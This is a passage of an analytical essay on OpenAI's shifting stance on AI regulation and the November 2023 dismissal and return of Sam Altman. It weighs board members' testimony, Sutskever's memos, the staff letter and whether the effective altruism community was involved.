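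*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the November 2026 elections, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local contests, so the results owed more to a strong year for Democrats than to either side's advertising.

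### Conviction or convenience

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI sought less regulation than safety groups did in Brussels, Sacramento and finally Washington. There is no known case from those years of it supporting a binding rule that would have burdened it much. Altman's record can still be read as sincere agreement with the safety community that weakened over time. He had argued for a regulator in 2015, when he had little to gain from it, and a person can want regulation in general while honestly objecting to each bill. This reading is harder to sustain because the objections between 2022 and 2025 always favored less regulation.

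Altman's argument about spare computing power raises a similar doubt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that building AGI soon might be safer because there would be less spare computing power, or "compute overhang". Altman's later plans for chip factories contradicted this, as Ngo complained. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that he had believed Altman partly because he was reluctant to be cynical about powerful people, and partly because Altman seemed so earnest.

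A shortage of the specialised chips that run OpenAI's products may explain the change. According to Tech Policy Press, Altman said at the 2023 hearing that the company did not have enough of them and would love people to use its products less. The shortage gave him a business reason to want more chips, even though the safety argument depended on chips staying scarce.

OpenAI's reversals are easier to understand if it was trying all along to shape the rules in its own favour. It could support licensing while Congress was unlikely to act, oppose SB 1047 when a governor might sign it, and help to amend SB 53 once it was law. This explanation is harder to reconcile with what happened in 2015, and with the 2023 proposals, which exempted most of the rivals OpenAI was supposedly trying to hold back.

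OpenAI and the safety community are best described as temporary allies in 2023, each useful to the other. Altman needed senators to trust him, and the safety community had spent years developing the ideas that made him sound responsible. Safety groups needed someone famous to say that AI could be catastrophic. The alliance didn't require either side to deceive the other, and neither controlled what the other did next. Safety groups used the attention to promote bills that OpenAI then opposed, and Kokotajlo and Saunders could quote Altman's calls for regulation against him.

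OpenAI's leaders may also have wanted different things from one another. Sutskever signed the extinction statement, while Brockman did not and later funded opposition to state regulation. In 2023 both were still on the board with Altman, and the company's public position could appear to be one they all shared because no law had yet forced them to take sides.

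## Why did the board dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and why was he back within days?

The board gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and refused to elaborate. Testimony and documents released since then support parts of that charge, though the directors got much of their evidence second-hand and did little to check it. Altman returned because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and because the directors had never explained the dismissal to them.

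### The deadlock over new directors

Sutskever testified in October 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, that he had been thinking about removing Altman since the autumn of 2022 or earlier. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he did not think it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That changed when three members left in 2023, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the outsiders D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

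Altman then clashed with other directors over who should fill the three empty seats, according to a New York Times reconstruction based on more than 25 interviews and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. While the seats stayed empty, four votes were enough to remove him. Three new directors friendly to Altman would have given him five of nine votes, counting his own and Brockman's.

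In October Toner's Georgetown think tank published "Decoding Intentions", a paper she had co-written about costly signals. These are actions that suggest a government or company means what it says, because it would lose something by bluffing. One of the paper's examples was Anthropic, which had delayed a product and so avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". An OpenAI director had compared the company unfavorably with a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI collected data.

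Altman phoned Toner to say the paper could cause problems. She called it merely academic and offered to apologise to the board, and he accepted. He then told OpenAI's executives by email that he had reprimanded her and that he did not feel the two of them were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

Accounts of what he did next conflict. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that Altman called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. In December 2023 someone familiar with his side told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. Both sides therefore accept that he wanted Toner removed, but disagree about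 whether he lied to do it.

If Toner had left the board, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining votes, enough to choose new directors. Altman had some reason to count on Sutskever, who thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point expressed support for it. But according to Toner, the directors were already talking quite seriously about firing Altman by late October. The quarrel over her seat can't have started those talks, but it gave the directors a reason to hurry, because their majority depended on Sutskever's vote.

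### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the discussions began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Toner and Sutskever had not had much contact before. After some conversations, the outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he was telling them.

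Sutskever gave the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman and wrote a similar one about Brockman. The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages probably covers both. On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and only to the outside directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear.

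Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the memo's claims. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also included a damaging claim about why Brockman had left an earlier job, without checking it with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

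The memo suggested that the directors speak to several other people at OpenAI, but Sutskever doesn't know whether they did. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The claims may still be true, but the directors dismissed the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars partly on evidence that a few phone calls might have strengthened or ruled out.

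Sutskever repeated the central charge at the trial in May 2026. According to 97.9 WEVE, he said that Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI towards any large aim, including building AGI safely, and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati confirmed many of the complaints but testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. She may have discussed his removal at length without favouring it, and Sutskever may have heard more agreement than she intended.

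### The complaints against Altman

Toner first spoke openly about the dismissal on a podcast in May 2024, two days after she and McCauley had criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board". An extract from the podcast appears in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

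Toner's best-known example was that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, she must have meant the directors from outside the company. One commenter on the forum pointed out that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" of a model that developers had been able to use since March 2022, so it may not have seemed worth reporting. That would excuse Altman for failing to foresee a sensation. But Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's.

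Three people familiar with the matter told the Times that the directors also suspected Altman of keeping things from them about a chip project he had discussed with investors in the Middle East that September. It isn't clear what they thought he had left out.

**Safety reviews.** OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review new models before release. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman also had not told the directors about a test that Microsoft ran in India without a review. Toner said inaccurate information of this kind made it "basically impossible" to know how well the safety processes worked.

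In a third case, Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, didn't need to go before the safety board. In Hagey's account, summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, the head lawyer denied saying this. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati answered "no" under oath when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

Sutskever put this episode in his memo without speaking to Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, and now says he didn't know whether the model went through the review. There is good evidence that Altman gave Murati a false account of the legal advice, but much less evidence that anyone released an unreviewed model. Zvi, who believes the board was right to dismiss Altman, thinks it would not have been crazy to skip the review and objects only to the alleged lie. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert hired by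 Musk's side, took a stricter view. He testified that a board could not accept a release without a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right.

The OpenAI Startup Fund had $175 million to invest in young companies. In the summer of 2023, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a director found out by chance that the fund was allegedly not paying the investors it was supposed to pay. After months of questions, the board learned that Altman personally owned it. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. His ownership is not in dispute. It doesn't mean that he kept the fund's profits, but Toner complained that he had constantly presented himself to the board as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

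**Conduct towards executives.** Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he undermined her and set executives against each other. In Hagey's account, Brockman reported to Murati but went straight to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. After she complained, Altman began bringing the head of human resources to his private meetings with her, and continued until she promised not to share her criticism with the board. Sutskever's memo covers these meetings in a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", though Sutskever never spoke to the head of human resources.

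Sutskever had a grievance of his own. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In October 2023, Altman promoted Pachocki to Sutskever's level. People familiar with the matter told the Times that Sutskever then threatened to quit, a claim his lawyer called "categorically false". The promotion may have made Sutskever angrier, but it came about a year after he started thinking about Altman's removal.

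On one point in the memo, Sutskever sided against one of OpenAI's safety leaders, Dario Amodei. Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands unfair and faulted Altman for failing to reject them outright.

McCauley said in a video deposition played to the jury that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. She said they had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Altman, testifying in person a few days later, said he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and was unaware of some of the specific accusations. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board".

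Toner conceded that Altman could give an innocent explanation for any single incident, but there were so many incidents that she and the others had stopped believing the explanations. The one about McCauley probably did the most harm, because the directors could and did ask McCauley about it, and did not need Murati or anyone's screenshots to judge it.

### From 17 to 22 November

The four directors voted one by one to dismiss Altman on a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of Thursday 16 November. At about noon the next day, Altman joined a call expecting to speak to Sutskever alone, but the outside directors were there too and told him he was fired. He asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but changed his mind within hours.

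The public statement named Murati to replace Altman and said Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that Pachocki and two other researchers also left. Tsai (2023) quotes an account of Sutskever telling employees that the dismissal was not a "hostile takeover" and was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission.

That afternoon the directors told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said that for legal reasons they couldn't explain how. One employee shouted that this was a coup. Kwon told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and Toner answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Her answer followed from OpenAI's charter, which put humanity ahead of the business, but it was a terrible thing to say to people whose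 jobs depended on that business. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer that day was "definitely" no. The executives demanded that the board resign by the evening.

On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. More than two dozen of his supporters gathered at his house in San Francisco to campaign for his return. Murati joined them and told the board she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, gave Altman his company's support and suggested that he could also work there. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. They were now open to having Altman back if he accepted new directors who could control him.

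Altman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday expecting to be reinstated. He and his allies had told the board to resign by 10 a.m. or everyone would leave. The two sides spent the day arguing about new directors, whether Altman should sit on the board and whether a law firm should investigate him. That evening the directors chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who favoured developing AI slowly. Only about a dozen people came when he spoke to the staff. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory, and invited their colleagues to join.

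By Monday morning, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them. The evening before, he had not responded when Brockman's wife begged him in tears to reconsider, but now he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

D'Angelo and Altman talked on Tuesday, and D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as a director. Altman liked the idea. He gave up his demand for a board seat and agreed to an investigation. OpenAI announced his return late that night in California, already 22 November on the East Coast. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft was to get a non-voting observer.

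### Why the directors gave in

The three outside directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman. The board had four members after he and Brockman left it, so the outsiders still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides. But refusing would have left them in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Many of them owned shares in OpenAI's business, and investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would fall through if OpenAI collapsed. But it's hard to say how many people signed for that reason. Some admired Altman, some resented a board that wouldn't explain itself, and most could see that their colleagues were signing. McCauley said the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil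 coup". Sutskever had worked with the staff for years and had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He testified that he was not worried about his own shares.

Shares could also discourage employees from criticizing OpenAI later. Under its exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company (Fortune, 2024). Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Still, an employee who thought the board had been right would have had little to gain from saying so when they left.

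Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Employees could expect to keep the same boss and colleagues, at a company with all the computing power they needed. Otherwise, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and some would have changed their minds. The board yielded, so nobody found out whether they would have left. Some may have signed because they expected the board to yield.

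The directors made all this much easier by saying so little. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit their public statements. When Nadella phoned D'Angelo on the first day to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke only in generalities. Zvi, drawing on Hagey's reporting, adds that the directors wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. But he points out that this can't explain why they didn't tell Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to run the company. She testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had counted on her support but lost it within a day.

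The directors had a better excuse for their secrecy beforehand, because they feared that Altman would mobilise his allies if he heard of the plan, as he did once he knew. But it also meant they could not prepare Microsoft or the senior staff for the news, or find out how either would react. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

He said at the trial that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He seems to have decided that an OpenAI run by Altman was better than none. His testimony from 2025 and 2026 does not suggest that he had come to trust Altman, and he still described the accusations in his memo as his honest view when he wrote them.

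### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Both had gained their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

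WilmerHale's review found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately recounted the decision and the reasons for it. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the review also found that they had moved too quickly to make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not say whether he lied, and the finding that the board reported its reasons accurately does not establish that those reasons were correct.

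WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* quotes Shear, who wrote on the night he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear wanted AI development to go slowly, so he had no obvious motive to play down such a disagreement, but he was new to the company and depended on what the directors told him.

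Other evidence suggests that safety was part of the background. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told the Times that some of them saw ChatGPT's success as at odds with building safe AI. Sutskever told the three outsiders he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article by Karen Hao summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported Farrow and Marantz's finding that some directors read the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role that affected the future of humanity.

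These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors had stopped trusting Altman, who told them whether models had passed their safety reviews, and they thought those reviews might one day matter enormously. They do not appear to have objected to a particular model or demanded a slower schedule. A board of ordinary businesspeople might also have fired a chief executive over the startup fund and the story about McCauley, but a board that feared AGI had more reason to think that giving him another chance was too risky.

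## Was the 2023 dismissal an act of the safety community?

Toner and McCauley both had close ties to effective altruism (EA), and within days of the dismissal many people were blaming the movement. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone in EA, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic helped to plan the vote. The complaints against Altman came from inside OpenAI, and the two EA-linked directors could not have dismissed him without Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had their own reasons. The suspicion did have some basis, because the board had been arguing for months about adding an AI safety expert, and within two days of firing Altman the directors were discussing whether Anthropic's chief executive should run OpenAI.

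### "Takeover" and "coup"

The directors already controlled OpenAI when they dismissed Altman. A majority of the board could remove the chief executive, and WilmerHale accepted in its review that the directors had acted within their discretion. The vote resembled a coup only in its secrecy and speed, since people who stage a coup normally seize power they have no right to.

Employees used the word "coup" from the first afternoon. When some asked Sutskever at a staff meeting whether the dismissal was one, he answered, "You can call it this way", according to a transcript that The Information reported. He said he understood why they chose the word but disagreed with it, because the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. He also admitted that removing people in a back room was "not ideal". The staff had lost a popular boss without an explanation, and they called it a coup because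 it felt illegitimate to them, whatever the bylaws allowed.

The word "coup" also helped Altman's side, since people rally against a coup more readily than against a personnel decision. In a passage of the New Yorker investigation that Zvi quotes, Altman described the operation he ran from his house that weekend as a "sort of government-in-exile", which implies that it was the rightful leadership. Six months later, Fortune still called Toner "the ringleader of a failed coup", even in an article that took her accusations seriously.

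Some of the board's defenders said it was Altman who had attempted a coup, by trying to get Toner off the board, though that would have been lawful too if he had found the votes. People at OpenAI seem to have used the word for any attempt to gain power that they had not been told about. According to Dario Amodei's notes, again as Zvi quotes them, Altman had years earlier summoned him and his sister Daniela and told them that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying so. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

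### Why Sutskever and D'Angelo voted for it

Altman's four opponents on the board needed all of their votes to dismiss him. Sutskever had started the discussions, and Toner testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

Sutskever is unlikely to have acted for the EA movement. He feared what AGI might do, but he disapproved of Toner's paper praising Anthropic and testified that he had only "vague knowledge" of her past at Open Philanthropy. He also had more money at risk than perhaps anyone else at the company. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes messages from that week in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, calculated the cost of paying employees for their shares. The total was $25 billion without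 Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them, which puts his stake at about $4 billion.

D'Angelo had been in a dispute over his own board seat. Toner said in her deposition, quoted by Heath, that D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran the chat platform Poe, which used models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed to draw the line at companies that trained their own advanced models, which Quora did not do.

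When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director made communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who was supervising them more closely.

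This is one side's account, and many people would object to a director whose product promoted OpenAI's rivals. But the account gives D'Angelo a motive unrelated to EA. D'Angelo also asked the questions, after a dinner with investors and founders, that exposed Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund. According to Toner, Altman proposed to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's presidential campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board afterwards. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley objected, and Altman dropped the idea. The proposal might have troubled any director who cared about the board's independence.

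The EA connection that people found for D'Angelo was a business friendship, which is weak evidence of a plot. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. D'Angelo had also signed the statement on extinction risk, but he negotiated Altman's return himself and was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

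### Did anyone outside the board help?

During Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, one of OpenAI's lawyers looked for a connection with Anthropic by asking about the personal ties that led from Toner, through Karnofsky, to the Amodeis. Sutskever confirmed the ties, though he was unsure about some of them. He did not testify that anyone had used these ties to discuss the vote beforehand. When asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director in November 2023, he said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. He then described the merger talks, which took place after the vote.

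The directors' poor preparation is better evidence against an outside plan. Open Philanthropy had spent years funding people who knew how to deal with journalists and politicians. If those people had known of the vote, they would surely have told the directors to prepare an explanation for the staff and Microsoft, and to make sure the interim chief executive supported them. This doesn't rule out a private conversation between a director and a friend, but the only documented encouragement came from OpenAI's own executives. *Time* and *The Washington Post* both reported that senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman, which helps explain why the directors expected more support from them. Murati disappointed the directors most. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This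 Week*.

However, safety researchers outside OpenAI had tried to use the board about a year earlier. Nathan Labenz describes this in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published days after the dismissal. His company was an OpenAI customer, and in August 2022 he received an early version of GPT-4. He joined the volunteers testing it for dangers and worked on it for two months, often alone. He supported releasing the model, but told OpenAI that it did not have GPT-4 under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

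OpenAI thanked him and would not discuss its plans. Friends in AI safety research then advised him to go to the board, and all agreed that it included serious people who would listen and act if necessary. The director he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI removed him from the project for talking to outsiders after another tester reported the conversation. OpenAI's staff told the director that he could not be trusted, and she wrote to thank him and say that she would handle the matter internally.

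These researchers clearly thought of some directors as members of their own community, and a shared power base would include that kind of access to the board. But when a warning from outside conflicted with what OpenAI's staff told her, the director believed the staff. Labenz thought the directors who later dismissed Altman were motivated mainly by the biggest questions about AI safety, and that it was unfair to call them "Effective Altruist cultists".

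### The fight over a safety seat

The best case for seeing the dismissal as the safety community's doing concerns the empty seats on the board. The evidence that Heath read names four AI safety experts whom the board considered in 2023:

- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety
- Paul Christiano
- Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley
- Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy

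Toner testified that Altman delayed, contributed significantly to the deadlock over adding a safety expert to the board, and mostly proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. His preference was defensible, since OpenAI was by then a fast-growing business and few of its directors had run one. But the choice also affected who controlled the company, because one more safety expert would have given people with ties to the safety community three of seven votes, a larger share than they had ever had.

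McCauley connected this fight with the dismissal in her deposition. A lawyer read her six possible reasons for the dismissal, and she agreed that all of them had counted. Four were about whether anyone could check that OpenAI was being careful. Three of these concerned the safety reviews of its models, and the fourth was Altman's delay over the safety expert. The other two reasons were his silence before ChatGPT's launch and his alleged lie that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The lawyer chose the reasons, so the list may leave out some that mattered more to McCauley.

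The directors have always denied that they dismissed Altman over AI safety. In her first interview after the dismissal, Toner attributed it to lost trust (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In 2026, the former directors told the jury that the reasons were concerns about his honesty and candour, and his resistance to oversight (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

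The directors had some reason to play down safety, because effective altruism had a poor reputation and a safety motive would have confirmed what their critics were saying. But they had no legal need to, since "we thought he was making AI dangerous" would have been an excellent justification under OpenAI's charter. Their denials that safety was the motive are believable in a narrow sense. They had no quarrel with Altman over how fast to build AI or which model to release, but the trust they had lost was largely in what he told them about safety.

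### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

That weekend the directors talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Dario Amodei. Witnesses and journalists disagree about whose idea it was. Palazzolo reported at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman.

Sutskever's testimony, two years later, is confused about who made the first contact. He first said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He then said that "they", apparently Anthropic, "reached out with a proposal" to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner telling the other directors about it on a call, probably on Saturday. On a second call, the Amodeis and at least one colleague expressed excitement about the idea but raised practical problems. The talks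 ended almost immediately.

Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger with Anthropic, but the only reason he could give was that he did not want it to happen. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he thought Toner was the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute wrote that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, but he had not quite said that.

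Toner disputed his account on social media as soon as the deposition came out, as Marketing AI Institute also reported. She said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not supported a merger. At the trial she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as support. Sutskever, who hated the idea, could have taken a director's willingness to hear Anthropic out as support, even if she did not see it that way.

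The merger plan collapsed so quickly that the directors and Anthropic seem to have been improvising. If Anthropic had known about the vote in advance, it would have had time to find the practical problems before anyone called a meeting. Nobody has said publicly what those problems were, but Microsoft's veto over mergers, which Amodei had discovered in 2019, would have been an obvious one if it was still in force.

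But it is significant that most of the directors were willing to consider giving OpenAI to Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. This was close to what OpenAI's charter had promised to do for a safety-conscious rival that was about to build AGI, though nobody claimed that Anthropic was. Of the events that weekend, this proposal was the closest to a takeover, but it came after the vote to dismiss Altman, and the director who had started the process of removing him opposed it.

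### What the safety staff did

All but a few dozen of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter demanding that the board resign. Even if everyone who didn't sign worked on safety and supported the directors, they were a small minority of the company. Sutskever signed the letter, and Leike stayed at OpenAI until May 2024, when he resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

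Employees could have signed the letter without trusting Altman. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that Monday that the dismissal was likely to move power over AI to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety than Altman's OpenAI did. Safety staff who agreed could have signed to keep the nonprofit in charge of the technology. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing, that he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Toner has said that employees believed they had to choose between Altman with full control and no company at all, and that many were afraid to oppose him.

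The directors could have appealed to existing discontent among employees. Understanding AI, citing The Atlantic, reported that ChatGPT's success had drawn computing power away from research and left safety-minded employees resentful. But the directors had told almost nobody what they were planning, so employees who shared their worries heard the news when everyone else did. By Monday the board had still given those employees no evidence, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

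### How EA got the blame

Some of OpenAI's executives wanted to cut the company's ties to EA before the vote. The Wall Street Journal reported that people at the company had worried about the movement for months, particularly after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried that November, and that some of the worry was about Toner. In the days before the dismissal, executives discussed whether to cut those ties in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. The discussion may have affected his timing, but some readers of the report went further and concluded that it had pushed him into acting.

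After the vote, outsiders had to guess at the directors' reasons. Lee traced Toner's seat to Karnofsky and listed the grants that connected her and McCauley to Open Philanthropy. He saw nothing improper in these relationships, but thought it hard to understand the dismissal without them. He then assumed that all four directors "believed they were protecting humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI". That was a reasonable guess on the third day, when almost nothing else was known, but the connections he cited involved only two of the four directors.

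Many effective altruists made the same assumption. In online arguments that weekend, one called the affair another Bankman-Fried situation, in which EAs had gained control of billions of dollars and acted irresponsibly. Another begged anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider. A more careful participant answered that Sutskever had probably started it, which turned out to be right. These people knew no more than reporters did, so if EA as a movement had planned the dismissal, many of its members were unaware of the plan.

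The board's silence let this explanation spread. Toner did not describe her reasons in detail until the following May. In an interview that month, quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said that the press had "way overplayed" her paper's part in the story. By then most people had made up their minds. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reported that OpenAI's new board rejected the accusations she and McCauley made that month. Blaming EA also suited the company, because a story about ideological outsiders drew attention away from complaints by Altman's own executives.

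### The four views after the dismissal

| View | What it predicts | What fits | What is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate groups** | Little support for the EA-linked directors among the staff | Almost everyone sided with Altman | Both sides fought for months over seats for safety experts |
| **A shared base that broke up** | A split, with safety-minded people on both sides | Sutskever voted for the dismissal, then signed the letter against it | The directors hardly consulted the safety staff |
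| **A bargain, or co-optation** | OpenAI drops allies it no longer needs | Executives talked of cutting EA ties before the vote | The directors acted first, and the first one Altman tried to remove was not from EA |
| **A single bloc** | A quarrel over who leads, between people who still want the same things | The directors considered putting Amodei in charge | Two of the four votes came from people outside the EA network |

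The staff letter is the most famous fact about that week, but it does little to show which of the four views is right. If OpenAI and the safety community were separate groups, the staff would have signed because they owed the directors nothing. If the two had a bargain, the staff would also have signed, because by 2023 the company could offer them far more than the safety community could. If the two were allies who had split, safety staff could have signed to join the side that still had a laboratory. Under any of the four views, people with shares to sell had a reason to sign.

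The departure of Toner and McCauley also does not help to decide between the four views. Almost any chief executive who returned after such a fight would have wanted the directors who fired him to leave, whether they were old allies, bought-off critics or strangers. The two directors' EA ties do not help either, because they are part of all four views.

Events before the vote are more revealing. If the safety community had never had much influence at OpenAI, as Habryka thought, Altman would have had little reason to resist adding another safety expert to the board, and his executives would have had little reason to worry about EA beyond its bad publicity. The single-bloc view does not easily explain why Sutskever helped to remove Altman and then objected to replacing him with Amodei. The other two views are both consistent with a relationship that was failing by the spring or summer of 2023,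 after ChatGPT had made OpenAI rich but before the vote.

Altman's attempt to remove D'Angelo complicates Tyre's version of the bargain, in which OpenAI turned on the people it had traded with, because D'Angelo was not one of them. Altman seems to have wanted a board that supervised him less, whoever sat on it, and both D'Angelo and the safety-minded directors were in the way. Otherwise, the evidence fits a bargain slightly better than a broken alliance. Allies inside a company would normally know who was on their side. Toner and McCauley had votes, but they had to rely on Sutskever and Murati to learn what was happening at OpenAI, and when they used their greatest power as directors and voted to fire Altman, he was on his way back in five days.

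## Did any shared power survive the 2023 dismissal?

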